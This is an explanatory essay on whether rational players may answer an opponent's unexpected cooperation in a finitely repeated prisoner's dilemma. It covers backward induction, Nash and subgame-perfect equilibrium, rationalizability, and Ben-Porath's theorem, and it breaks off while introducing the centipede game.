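# Can Rational Players Depart from the Nash Equilibrium of a Finitely Repeated Game After an Opponent Cooperates in the First Round?

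## What is the game, and why does the standard argument say to defect from the first round?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less when both defect than when both cooperate. In the finitely repeated version, the same two players play a fixed number of rounds, which both know in advance, and see each other's moves after every round. The standard answer in game theory is that rational players will defect in every round. Game theorists and philosophers have argued about that answer for more than seventy years, partly because it leaves the players much worse off than mutual cooperation would, and partly because it is hard to say what it implies once a player has cooperated.

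Suppose Ann and Ben will play ten rounds. Each has worked through the standard argument and assumes that the other has too, so each expects ten rounds of defection. In round one Ann defects and Ben cooperates, which Ann had thought there was no chance he would do. Ben may have cooperated by accident. He may not reason the way she thought he did, or he may reason very well and be inviting her to cooperate. The puzzle is what Ann can rationally believe and do in round two.

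### The game in numbers

In every round Ann and Ben earn points according to this table, with Ann's points first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore better for her either way, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses the customary letters for these payoffs: T, the temptation, for defecting on a cooperator (here 5); R, the reward, for mutual cooperation (3); P, the punishment, for mutual defection (1); and S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating with a defector (0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S produce the dilemma. With these numbers, steady cooperation also beats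 taking turns exploiting each other, because over two rounds each player gets 6 points by cooperating and only 5 by taking turns.

Repetition makes the game far larger than the table suggests. A *history* is the record of both players' moves so far. There is one empty history before round one, four possible histories before round two, and sixteen before round three. Over ten rounds, there are 349,525 situations in which a player might have to move. A *strategy* is a complete plan that specifies a move for every one of them, including those that the plan itself would prevent. For example, a strategy can include the instruction "Defect in round one, and if I somehow cooperated there, defect in round two as well." Lindgren and Verendel (2013) calculate in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that, even counting only strategies that respond solely to the opponent's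 past moves, there are on the order of 10^308 strategies for ten rounds.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies such that neither player could get a higher total by changing strategy alone. Two players who always defect, whatever has happened in earlier rounds, are in Nash equilibrium. If Ben will defect whatever Ann does, she gets 0 instead of 1 each time she cooperates, so she does best by defecting in all ten rounds for a total of 10.

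Two players who cooperate throughout would get 30 each, three times what they get from constant defection, but this is not an equilibrium. Even if Ben would answer any defection by defecting for the rest of the game, Ann can cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when he has no round left to respond. That gives her 27 plus 5, or 32. The gap between the payoffs from constant defection and from cooperation widens as the game gets longer. *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022), a paper on an alternative to Nash equilibrium, uses the same four payoffs in a game of 100 rounds. Two players who cooperate until the last round have 297 points each before either has any reason to defect, compared with 100 each for constant defection.

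### From round ten back to round one

The argument for defecting from the first round uses *backward induction*. We solve the last round, treat that solution as fixed, solve the round before it, and continue back to the first. Each step back requires slightly stronger assumptions about what each player believes about the other.

In round ten, Ann's move cannot change the points she has already collected, and Ben has no later round in which to reward or punish her. She therefore faces the one-round table and defects. To reach this conclusion, she only has to want more points; she doesn't need to believe anything about Ben.

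Ann's cooperating in round nine will not lead Ben to cooperate in round ten if he is rational, meaning that he picks whatever brings the highest expected total given his beliefs, because he will then defect in round ten for the reason just given. So Ann will get exactly 1 point in round ten whatever she does in round nine. Defecting in round nine gives her 5 + 1 rather than 3 + 1 if Ben cooperates in that round, and 1 + 1 rather than 0 + 1 if he defects, so she defects. This time she has to believe that Ben is rational, whatever has happened in the first eight rounds.

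In round eight, cooperating could benefit Ann only if it led Ben to cooperate in round nine. He will defect there, as she would, if he is rational and believes that she is rational. The argument for defecting in round eight therefore requires Ann to believe both that Ben is rational and that he believes she is. She then expects 2 points from the last two rounds whatever she does in round eight. Adding 2 to every entry of the table doesn't change which action is better, so she defects.

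In general, at round *t* the later rounds are worth 10 − *t* points whatever happens now, and Ann's reasoning uses 10 − *t* layers of belief about rationality. In round one there are nine layers, beginning with Ann's beliefs that Ben is rational, that Ben believes she is rational, and that Ben believes she believes he is rational. A game of 100 rounds would require ninety-nine. Game theorists usually avoid counting layers by assuming common knowledge of rationality, which is the infinite series of such beliefs.

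The induction needs a known last possible round to start from, but the players need not know exactly how long the game will last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Gregory Kavka with observing that a commonly known upper bound is enough, since players who reached that bound would defect there, and the induction could work backward from that point.

The other condition is that the beliefs must survive anything that happens. When Ann works out what to do in round nine, she has to consider every history that could lead there, and among them is the one in which she and Ben have cooperated eight times running. At that history she is supposed to be confident that Ben will defect in round ten, although he has never yet defected. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz among others, calls this an even less realistic assumption than the long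 stack of beliefs itself. Ben's cooperation in round one puts Ann at a history of just this kind, only much earlier. (The induction yields defection at every history, which is more than Nash equilibrium by itself demands; game theorists call the stronger condition subgame perfection.)

### Why the goal has to be total points

So far we have assumed that Ann and Ben each try to maximize their total points over the ten rounds. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues in *Iterated prisoner dilemmas* that this assumption has to be stated, because on the usual understanding of the numbers in a game table there would be nothing to discuss.

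Game theorists usually read those numbers as utilities. In orthodox economics, utility summarizes what a person would choose, so a round in which Ann would choose to cooperate is by definition not a prisoner's dilemma for her. Philosophers more often take utility to measure how much a person wants an outcome, and add that a rational person ought to take an option that is better in every case. On that reading, Ann ought to defect in any true prisoner's dilemma. Either way, if 5, 3, 1 and 0 already expressed everything Ann cares about when she makes a move, she should defect in all ten rounds whatever she believes about Ben, and the argument would not need induction.

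Schwarz's example has 100 rounds. Each player gets $10 per round if both cooperate and $5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose you are convinced that your opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying your previous move. You would collect $1,005 by cooperating until the last round and defecting there, but $510 by defecting throughout. If you want money, the first plan is clearly better, so defecting in every round is a mistake under at least one possible belief about the opponent. Schwarz concludes that the single rounds were never true prisoner's dilemmas and that we shouldn't call their payoffs utilities. In Ann's game, if she held the same belief about Ben, she would expect 32 points from the first plan and 14 from defecting throughout.

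Few game theorists have changed their vocabulary in response to this objection, and calling the rounds prisoner's dilemmas does little harm. But the objection seems right in substance, and it is easy to meet by stating what the players want. The numbers in the table are points, like money, and each player wants the largest total over all the rounds. Neither cares when the points come, how the other fares, or whether the result is fair. The induction then has to show that no belief a player could reasonably hold about the other makes cooperating better than defecting. The assumption also makes round two harder for Ann. It is true of Ben by stipulation, but Ann knows this only in the sense that she was sure of it before he moved, and someone who cared about fairness might well have opened by cooperating, as Ben did.

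### Flood and Dresher's hundred rounds

In January 1950, before the game had a name, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play it for 100 rounds (Roth 1993, *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*). Flood and Dresher were mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with military clients. The payoffs slightly favored one player, Column, over the other, Row. Mutual cooperation paid Row half a penny and Column a penny. Mutual defection paid Row nothing and Column half a penny. If only one player defected, he got one penny if he was Row or two if he was Column, and the cooperator lost a penny.

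In equilibrium, Row would have finished with nothing and Column with 50 cents. Full cooperation would have given them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents, which Flood and Dresher took as evidence against the idea that people tend to play Nash equilibria. The players were the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams. According to a story from the economist Barkley Rosser, reprinted by Econlib (2013), Williams tried cooperation first, and Alchian was slow to reciprocate but eventually did. Cooperation then broke down just before the end. The story is a second-hand recollection from some sixty years later, so it is weak evidence, but if it is accurate, Ann's predicament arose in the first experiment on the game.

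The experiment was meant to test John Nash's equilibrium concept, and Flood and Dresher printed his comment on it in their report. Nash objected that the players were playing "one large multimove game", in which a strategy includes reactions to what the other player has done, rather than making 100 separate choices. He said constant defection was still the only true equilibrium of that large game, but that another pair of strategies, in which each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects in every later round, is "very nearly at equilibrium". The gain from deviating is indeed small. Against such an opponent, the best deviation is to defect only in round 100, which in Flood and Dresher's game would have gained Row half a penny on top of 50 cents and Column one penny on top of a dollar.

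Nash also doubted that anybody could carry the induction through 100 rounds, and compared it with the "Hangman's Paradox", in which a judge tells a prisoner that he will hang on some day next week and will not know beforehand which. The prisoner rules out the last day, since by then he would know, then the day before it, and so on until no day remains. He is then hanged midweek, to his surprise. The two puzzles may not have the same structure. *The surprise examination or unexpected hanging paradox*, a survey of the hanging puzzle, treats them as essentially distinct but allows that the parallel might still suggest new ideas to game theorists. Nash expected real players to use something close to the cooperate-until-crossed strategies, with some aggression at the end and "perhaps a few sallies, to test the opponent's mettle". The inefficiency of the two men surprised him, and he wrote, "One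 would have thought them more rational." Flood and Dresher thanked him and kept to their own interpretation.

The mathematician Howard Raiffa, who became interested in the same game at about the same time, ran informal trials of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, neither his "tutored" nor his "untutored" subjects behaved as backward induction predicts. Raiffa and the psychologist R. Duncan Luce went on to write *Games and Decisions* (1957), which contains the earliest known use in print of the name "prisoner's dilemma". They accepted that constant defection is the equilibrium but doubted that sensible people would play it. Their suggestion that reasonable men will cooperate when the game repeats became known as the Luce and Raiffa conjecture. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, discussed recent experiments that had found little cooperation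 and so seemed not to support the conjecture. He compared them with results showing much more cooperation and attributed the discrepancy to differences in technique between economists and psychologists. Later experimenters have mostly found substantial cooperation that declines towards the end.

A defender of the induction can dismiss all this, since people who fail to reason nine or ninety-nine steps deep are no counterexample to a claim about those who succeed. Lindgren and Verendel, who study complex systems at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, raise a difficulty that the defender cannot attribute to human weakness. A player in Ann's position knows that Ben is not playing the Nash equilibrium, and she can see that she would score more if cooperation took hold. She will finish with 14 points and Ben with 9 if both defect for the remaining nine rounds, compared with 32 and 27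 if both cooperate. She could keep defecting, as the induction implies, or start to cooperate and look for the right moment to stop. No fixed rule can tell both players when to stop, because a player who knew the other's stopping round would gain 2 points by stopping one round earlier. Lindgren and Verendel think one can imagine rational players who choose either course. Which course is right depends on what a player should conclude about an opponent who was supposed to defect in the first round but cooperated, and the induction leaves that open.

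## Does Nash equilibrium forbid answering cooperation with cooperation?

Nash told Flood and Dresher that constant defection was the only true equilibrium of their 100-round game. He was right that two players who follow equilibrium strategies defect in every round, however many rounds there are. But many equilibrium pairs of strategies lead to those moves, and in some of them Ann would cooperate in round two if Ben had cooperated in round one.

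### Why players always defect in equilibrium

The *equilibrium path* is the sequence of moves that occurs when both players follow their equilibrium strategies. Every other history is *off the path*. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players defect in every round on the path of every Nash equilibrium.

To prove it, suppose there were an equilibrium in which somebody cooperates on the path. Say the last round in which this happens is round seven, and Ann cooperates in it. Both players defect on the path after that, so Ann gets 1 point in each of rounds eight, nine and ten. Now suppose she instead follows her plan through round six and defects from round seven on. In round seven she gains 2 points if Ben cooperates and 1 point if he defects. Ben may respond to her defection, but the worst he can do is defect in the later rounds, which still gives her the 1 point per round she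 was getting anyway. Her total is therefore higher, so the original pair of strategies was not an equilibrium.

If the players randomize, we look instead for the last round in which someone cooperates with positive probability, and the same change of plan raises that player's expected total. Dall'Ara's lecture handout *Repeated Games with Observable Actions* gives the proof for this case.

The argument resembles backward induction but assumes much less. Rasmusen (2005) points out in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information* that the proof only concerns the moves players actually make. It also doesn't require any of the nine layers of belief about rationality. In a Nash equilibrium each strategy is a best reply to the other player's actual strategy, so we only need to check whether Ann could raise her total given what Ben is going to do.

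Neyman notes in *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that the result also holds for every *correlated equilibrium*. In such an equilibrium, an outside party draws a pair of strategies by lottery and privately tells each player which one to use, and neither can gain by disobeying. The proof carries over because Ann gains by defecting in the last cooperative round whichever strategy Ben was told to use. A mediator therefore can't get them to cooperate by coordinating their strategies.

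### Where the proof would fail

The proof works because the players get one point each in the one-round equilibrium, which is also the most Ann can guarantee herself in a round. Game theorists call this guaranteed amount her *minmax payoff*, the lowest payoff the other player can force on her if she responds as well as she can. Since Ann already gets her minmax payoff after round seven, Ben cannot threaten her with a lower one.

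Dall'Ara shows what can happen when the two numbers differ. The one-round game below uses specific values in place of the handout's letters and lists Row's points first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays top** | −2, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Row plays bottom** | −3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Column always does better with right, and Row's best reply to right is bottom, so the only equilibrium of a single round gives both players 0. But a two-round game has an equilibrium in which Row opens with top and loses a point. Column plays right in round one and plans to play right again if Row opened with top, but left if Row opened with bottom. Opening with top gives Row −1 and then 0. Opening with bottom gives Row 0 in round one, but then Column plays left, and the best Row can do against that is −2. The threat works because Column can push Row far below the equilibrium payoff of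 0, whereas Ben can't push Ann below 1.

Equilibrium rules out cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because the one-round equilibrium payoffs equal the minmax payoffs. This condition can hold even when neither player has a dominant move, meaning one that is better whatever the opponent does, as defecting is in the prisoner's dilemma. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, gives an example in which both players randomize in equilibrium and finite repetition still adds no new equilibrium payoff. Osborne and Rubinstein, in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, credit the general result to Benoît and Krishna in the 1980s and note that Luce and Raiffa had already argued for it in the case of the prisoner's dilemma.

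### What Ann may plan for rounds that never happen

Suppose that Ann and Ben both always defect. Ann's strategy has to cover 349,525 situations, but only ten of them arise if both players follow their strategies. In another 1,013, Ann has defected every time but Ben has cooperated at least once, so Ben could bring them about by changing his strategy. The other 348,502 all come after Ann herself has cooperated. She will never face them while she follows her strategy, whatever Ben does, so she can change what it prescribes in them in any way and the two strategies will still be in equilibrium.

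Ann's instructions for the 1,013 situations that Ben could bring about matter because they affect his best reply. If she would reward him well enough for cooperating, always defecting would no longer be his best reply, and the pair of strategies would no longer be an equilibrium. The instructions don't affect her own points against a Ben who always defects, because she never carries them out. She can therefore choose any instructions for these situations that don't let Ben do better than he would by always defecting.

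This condition is easy to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two strategies as being in Nash equilibrium with constant defection. In the first, a player defects unless she herself has cooperated twice before. This works because her opponent can't trigger her cooperation. In the second, she defects unless her opponent cooperated at, for example, the fifteenth opportunity. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the opponent would give up 1 point by cooperating there and gain 4 by exploiting even a single cooperative reply, so he would no longer want to defect throughout. Rasmusen's example is a player who defects until the opponent has cooperated ten times and always cooperates after that. He correctly calls this a best reply to constant defection, but constant defection is a best reply to it only if the game is short enough. With our payoffs, the opponent gives up 10 points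 by cooperating ten times and gains 4 in each later round, so the two strategies are in equilibrium in a game of twelve rounds but not in one of thirteen.

### The Follower

The simplest way for Ann to match Ben's first move is to play as what Lindgren and Verendel call a Follower. She defects in round one. If Ben cooperates in that round, she cooperates from round two through some round *k*, as long as he keeps cooperating, and then defects for the rest of the game. If Ben defects in round one, she keeps defecting.

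Suppose that Ann is a Follower and Ben always defects. Neither ever cooperates, and Ann can't do better against him. To see whether Ben could do better against her, suppose he cooperates in round one. He gets S, because she defects. He can then cooperate with her for a while, getting R each time, and defect in some round *j* no later than *k*, which gives him T. After that both defect. His total for the first *j* rounds is S + (*j* − 2)R + T, compared with *j*P if he had always defected.

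Each round that Ben puts off his defection adds R to the first total and P to the second, so he should wait as long as he can. He shouldn't wait past round *k*, because Ann will defect in the following round anyway and he would have taken R in round *k* when he could have had T. His best alternative is therefore to defect in round *k* exactly, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium if and only if

S + (*k* − 2)R + T ≤ *k*P.

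The length of the game doesn't appear in this condition. The same inequality limits how long Ann can go on cooperating, since *k* can be at most (2R − S − T) / (R − P).

Suppose T, R, P and S are 1.1, 1, 0.8 and 0. Mutual defection is then nearly as good as mutual cooperation, and a player who cooperates alone loses a lot.

| Ann would cooperate through round | Ben's best total for those rounds if he cooperates first | His total for those rounds if he always defects | Equilibrium? |
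|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 5 | 4.1 | 4.0 | No |

Up to *k* = 4, the rewards Ann would offer don't make up for the 0.8 points Ben gives up in round one. Lindgren and Verendel point out that Ben can be a Follower too, as long as he would not cooperate longer than she would. So Ann and Ben could both be willing to cooperate through round four if the other went first, but would still defect for all ten rounds because neither gains by going first.

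For *k* above 2, Lindgren and Verendel give the same condition but with a strict inequality. Equality is enough, because Ben then has no reason to switch. For *k* = 2 they give 2P > S + R, which is wrong because it compares constant defection with cooperating in both of the first two rounds. Ben does better by cooperating once and then defecting in round two while Ann is cooperating, for a total of S + T. The correct condition is therefore S + T ≤ 2P, which is the general formula with *k* = 2. For example, if T, R, P and S are 1.5, 1, 0.6 and 0, their condition holds, but Ben would get 1.5 points from the first two rounds by cooperating once and only 1.2 by defecting in both. Their set of strategies includes the one he would use, a conditional cooperator who stops after round one. The error makes these equilibria look more common than they are, but it doesn't affect their simulations of evolving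 populations, which calculate the score of every strategy against every other directly.

### What the running example allows

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the condition fails for every *k*. At *k* = 2, Ben would get 5 points from the first two rounds by cooperating once, against 2 by defecting, and each further round adds 3 to the first total and 1 to the second. In fact, no Nash equilibrium of this game has Ann cooperating with certainty in round two after Ben cooperates in round one. If she did, he could get 0 in round one, 5 in round two and at least 1 in each of the other eight rounds, for a total of at least 13 instead of 10.

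But she can cooperate with some probability. Suppose that after Ben's cooperative first move she cooperates in round two with probability *q*, and always defects after that. If he cooperates in round one and defects in round two, he expects 0 + 5*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 4*q*, from the two rounds. Defecting in both rounds would give him 2, so he gains nothing by cooperating first as long as *q* is at most 1/4. In general the limit on *q* is (P − S) / (T − P), which is what he loses by cooperating alone for one round divided by what he gains from one cooperative reply.

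Ann can also require Ben to cooperate more times before she does. Suppose she defects in the first four rounds and cooperates in round five if and only if he cooperated in all four. Meeting this condition loses him 4 points, and exploiting her cooperation in round five gains him 4. He breaks even, so her strategy and constant defection form an equilibrium, and this time she can be certain to cooperate when he meets the condition.

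These limits exist because Ann's plan must not give Ben a reason to cooperate in round one, not because of any payoff she would lose by cooperating. Once he has cooperated anyway, she can no longer influence that choice, so whether she should cooperate depends on what she expects him to do in the remaining rounds. Nash equilibrium does not restrict that expectation, because it only requires each player's strategy to be a best reply on the equilibrium path.

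### Selten's objection

The economist Reinhard Selten thought that this left too much open. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, explain his point with a small game. Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives her 2 points and Player 2 5 points. Otherwise, Player 2 chooses either 4 points for her and 1 for himself, or nothing for both. In one Nash equilibrium, Player 2 plans to choose nothing for both, so Player 1 ends the game. Player 2's plan is foolish because carrying it out would lose him a point, but he never has to carry it out. Ending the game is sensible for Player 1 only because she expects him to follow this plan. If she did let him move, he would take the 1 point, and she would get 4.

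Ann's plan as a Follower has a similar flaw, although it is a promise and Player 2's was a threat. In the game with payoffs of 1.1, 1, 0.8 and 0, Ben's strategy is to defect in every round, whatever has happened before. If he somehow cooperated in round one, he would still defect in round two under this strategy. Ann would then lose 0.8 by cooperating, so the cooperation she plans would not be a best reply if she ever had to carry it out.

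Selten's remedy was to require the players' strategies to be best replies to each other after every history, including those the strategies would not produce. The rounds that remain after any history form a game called a *subgame*, and a pair of strategies that meets the requirement is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. Selten first called it "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), he judged that name premature because some difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained, so he renamed the concept and defined a stricter one.

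If we require subgame perfection, Ann can't answer cooperation with cooperation. After the first round, nine rounds remain, and the players' strategies must also form a Nash equilibrium of that nine-round prisoner's dilemma. We already know that every such equilibrium leads to constant defection, so Ann must defect in round two. The same reasoning applies after every other history, so the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is the one in which both players defect in all 349,525 situations. Selten's stricter concept of perfect equilibrium selects the same one, because he showed that every game of this kind has at least one perfect equilibrium and that all of them are subgame perfect.

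Subgame perfection allows cooperation in some finitely repeated games. Osborne and Rubinstein discuss an example from Benoît and Krishna in which mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Each player also has a third move. If both choose it, they get half a point each, and if only one does, neither gets anything. Mutual defection is an equilibrium of a single round, and so is choosing the third move together, since a player who switches gets nothing. The players can then cooperate until three rounds before the end and defect in the last three, on the understanding that if anyone defects early, both will use the third move from then on. An early defector gains 1 point and loses at least 1.5, and the players would be willing to carry out the punishment. Ann and Ben have no such punishment, because the prisoner's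 dilemma has only one equilibrium in a single round.

Subgame perfection, like the induction, requires Ann to keep treating Ben as rational whatever he has done. According to Hillas and Kohlberg, game theorists who have dropped that assumption after a deviation have found few requirements left beyond those of Nash equilibrium. So the case for making Ann defect in round two depends on assuming that Ben's first move should not change her opinion of him.

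### What it means to depart from the equilibrium

When Ben cooperates in round one, the game leaves the equilibrium path. Every later history includes his cooperative move, so Ann cannot return the game to the path, whether she defects or cooperates in round two. If "departing from the equilibrium" means leaving the path, she no longer has a choice about whether to depart.

A player can also depart from her own equilibrium strategy by making a different move from the one it specifies for her situation. Ben did this too, if he had meant to defect throughout. Ann doesn't necessarily depart from hers by cooperating in round two. If the payoffs are 1.1, 1, 0.8 and 0 and she is a Follower with *k* = 4, her strategy prescribes cooperating, and she would depart from it by defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she can't be following an equilibrium strategy if she was certain to cooperate, but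 she may be following one if she had planned to cooperate with probability 1/4 or less. Someone who saw only her move couldn't tell which she had planned.

Finally, Ann can depart from the subgame-perfect strategy. The only such strategy is to defect after every history, so any cooperative move by Ann departs from it, whatever Ben has done. Someone who claims that equilibrium requires her to defect with certainty in round two must mean subgame-perfect equilibrium, since Nash equilibrium doesn't require it.

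## Does a shared belief in rationality before play rule out a cooperative first move?

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's actual strategy. But before play, Ann and Ben have only beliefs about each other's strategies, and a rational player's beliefs can be false. Suppose instead that both are rational and that, before round one, each is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Game theorists call this *common belief in rationality at the outset*. It doesn't limit what Ann or Ben may believe after a move they had been certain would not happen. Under this assumption, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both players must defect throughout a two-round game, but in any longer game Ben can cooperate first and Ann can cooperate in response.

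### Rational players who misjudge each other

Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently described what rationality requires when players don't know each other's strategies. They called a strategy *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about what the opponent will do, the strategy expected of the opponent is a best reply to some belief that he might hold, and so on.

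Bernheim illustrates this with a game in which each player has four strategies. In the only equilibrium, both players choose their second strategy and get 3 points each. But A's first strategy is best against B's third, B's third is best against A's third, A's third is best against B's first, and B's first is best against A's first. Each of these four strategies is a best response to another, so all four are rationalizable, although none is part of the equilibrium. Two players who used only these strategies, and were equally good at outguessing each other, would average 3.5 points each.

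Battigalli and Bonanno, in a survey of the field, describe how to find the rationalizable strategies of any finite game. We strike out every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief. Then we strike out those that are best replies only to beliefs that give some chance to a strategy already struck out, and repeat until we can strike out no more. The remaining strategies are exactly those that players might choose given rationality and common belief in it. Battigalli and Bonanno stress that the procedure does not require anyone's beliefs to be true.

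To get from a shared belief in rationality to Nash equilibrium, we have to assume that the players know something more about each other. In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) show that if each player is rational and knows which strategy the other has chosen, their strategies form an equilibrium. For two players they also prove a result that requires less. Suppose each knows the game, knows that the other is rational, and knows what the other expects him to do. Then the two expectations form a Nash equilibrium. If Colin thinks Rowena might play a certain strategy, and he knows that she is rational and what she expects of him, that strategy has to be a best reply to her expectation. The same holds for any strategy Rowena thinks Colin might play. The proof doesn't use the infinite series of beliefs about beliefs that many game theorists, including Aumann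 and Brandenburger, had thought equilibrium needed.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by luck. Still, it is hard to see how Ann and Ben could learn each other's expectations just by thinking. Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, cite the textbook view that equilibrium is "rationality plus correct beliefs" and conclude that strategic reasoning alone cannot produce equilibrium.

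### The chain in two rounds

Suppose Ann and Ben play only two rounds, and Ben cooperates in round one and defects in round two. This is his best reply if he expects Ann to be a Follower, who defects in round one and copies his first move in round two. He would get 0 and then 5, for a total of 5. Cooperating twice would give him 3, and defecting in round one would give him at most 2.

Ann can justify being a Follower if she expects Ben always to defect. She would then get 2 points, the most anyone can get against constant defection, and would never have to carry out her plan for when he cooperates. Constant defection is a best reply to itself, so the chain of beliefs can go on forever, and Ben's first move and Ann's answer are both rationalizable. If they played these strategies, they would take turns exploiting each other and finish with 5 points each instead of 2.

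The problem with Ann's plan is that only one round remains after Ben cooperates, and no belief about him could make cooperating her better choice in that round.

To exclude such plans, game theorists require *sequential rationality*, which means that at every history her own strategy allows, Ann chooses whatever maximizes her expected total given her beliefs at that point. A sequentially rational Ann defects in round two whatever has happened. If Ben is certain that she is sequentially rational, he knows that cooperating in round one can't earn him anything later, so he defects. Ann reasons the same way about him, so in a two-round game both players always defect if each is sequentially rational and certain that the other is. From here on, "rational" means sequentially rational.

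### The chain in three rounds

The reasoning works again with a third round, because Ann now responds in round two, when she can still hope for cooperation in return. Ben cooperates in round one and defects in rounds two and three. Ann is a Follower, and round two is the only round in which she might cooperate. This table gives their strategies and the beliefs behind them.

| Player | Strategy | Certain before play that |
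|---|---|---|
| Ben | Cooperate, defect, defect | Ann is a Follower |
| Ann | Follower: defect, then cooperate if Ben did, then defect | Ben always defects |
| Ben, as Ann imagines him | Always defect | Ann always defects |
| Ann, as that Ben imagines her | Always defect | Ben always defects, and so on |

Ann expects Ben to defect in every round, so she expects 3 points, the most she can get against him. If he cooperates in round one, which she thought had no chance of happening, she has to form a new belief. Suppose she now believes that he wants to get cooperation going, and that he will cooperate in round two and then copy her round-two move in round three. Over those two rounds, she expects 3 + 5 = 8 from cooperating and then defecting, 5 + 1 = 6 from defecting twice, 3 + 3 = 6 from cooperating twice, and 5 from defecting and then cooperating, so cooperating in round two is her best choice.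 In round three she defects whatever Ben has done, which is also best. Her strategy is therefore rational at every history it allows.

Ben expects 0 from round one, 5 from round two and 1 from round three, for a total of 6. He would get 3 by always defecting. If he cooperated in round two as well, he would get 0 + 3 + 1 = 4, and cooperating in round three would only lower his total by a point. So 6 is the most he can get if Ann plays as he expects.

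Ben is certain that Ann has the strategy and beliefs in the table, and she is rational given those beliefs. Ann is certain that Ben always defects because he expects her always to defect, and such a Ben is rational too. The Ben she imagines is certain that Ann is a rational constant defector, and the same beliefs repeat at every higher level. Before play, neither player believes at any level that anyone is irrational, so Ben's first move and Ann's answer are both consistent with common belief in rationality at that point.

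After round one, Ann no longer believes that Ben is rational. She expects him to copy her move in round three, so he would be willing to cooperate in the last round, which no rational player does. The assumption allows her to change her mind because it covers only what she believed before play. The stricter assumption of *strong belief in rationality* would require her to go on believing Ben is rational as long as some rational strategy could explain his moves.

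When they play, Ben cooperates in round one while Ann defects, Ann cooperates in round two while Ben defects, and both defect in round three. Each finishes with 6 points, twice what constant defection would have given them. Ben was right about Ann, but she was wrong about him both before and after round one. In Aumann and Brandenburger's terms, she didn't know what he expected of her. She thought he expected constant defection, but he was counting on her to cooperate in round two.

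### Longer games and other payoffs

The same beliefs work in the ten-round game, with small additions. After Ben's first move, Ann expects him to cooperate in round two, copy her in round three, and defect from then on. She expects 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 points from the remaining nine rounds if she cooperates once, and 5 + 1 + 7 = 13 if she never does. By defecting from round two on, Ben gets 13 points in all instead of 10. Because of this gain, no Nash equilibrium of this game includes Ann's cooperative reply. She can plan it here because she is sure Ben will never take advantage of it.

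With other payoffs, the chain may need more rounds. If T, R, P and S are 1.1, 1, 0.8 and 0, Ben would get 1.9 points in three rounds by cooperating first and 2.4 by always defecting. For Ben to gain by cooperating first, Ann would have to cooperate for longer, which she can do in a game of six rounds. When she sees him cooperate, she may come to believe that he will keep cooperating as long as she does. Her best plan would then be to cooperate through round five and defect in round six. Ben then does best to cooperate through round four and defect in round five, for a total of 4.9 points, compared with 4.8 for always defecting.

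In all these games, any cooperation between Ann and Ben depends on a surprise, because common belief in rationality has infinitely many layers. With fewer layers, they could both expect to cooperate for most of the game. Take ten rounds with our usual payoffs. If Ann is rational but has no particular view of Ben's rationality, she may expect him to cooperate to the end as long as she does. Her best reply is then to cooperate through round nine and defect in round ten, which gives her 32 points. If she is certain that he is rational, she knows he will defect in round ten, so she has no reason to cooperate in round nine as long as he has played as she expected. She may still expect him to cooperate through round nine, in which case she cooperates through round eight and gets 30. Each further layer of belief removes another round of cooperation, and nine layers, the number used in the induction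 for round one, remove them all. *Finite rationalizability and cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1987), published in *Economics Letters*, examines rationalizability with only finitely many such steps.

### Ben-Porath's theorem

In *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backwards Induction in Perfect-Information Games*, Ben-Porath (1997) studies games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, and where no two endings give a player the same payoff. He proves that if there is common belief in rationality at the outset, the possible outcomes are exactly those that survive a simple deletion procedure. First, we delete once every *weakly dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some alternative never does worse and sometimes does better. Then we repeatedly delete every *strongly dominated* strategy, meaning one for which some alternative always does better,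 until none is left. The backward induction outcome always survives, but in many games others do too.

One such game is the *centipede*, which the economist Robert Rosenthal invented. Two players take turns to stop the game or pass, and the first player should stop at once according to backward induction. Ben-Porath works through a four-move version in *Rationality, Nash Equilibrium and Backward Induction in Perfect Information Games* (1992), the working paper that preceded the article. Player 2 gets 2 points if he stops at his first turn. He gets 1 if he passes and Player 1 then stops, and he can get 4 if she passes again.

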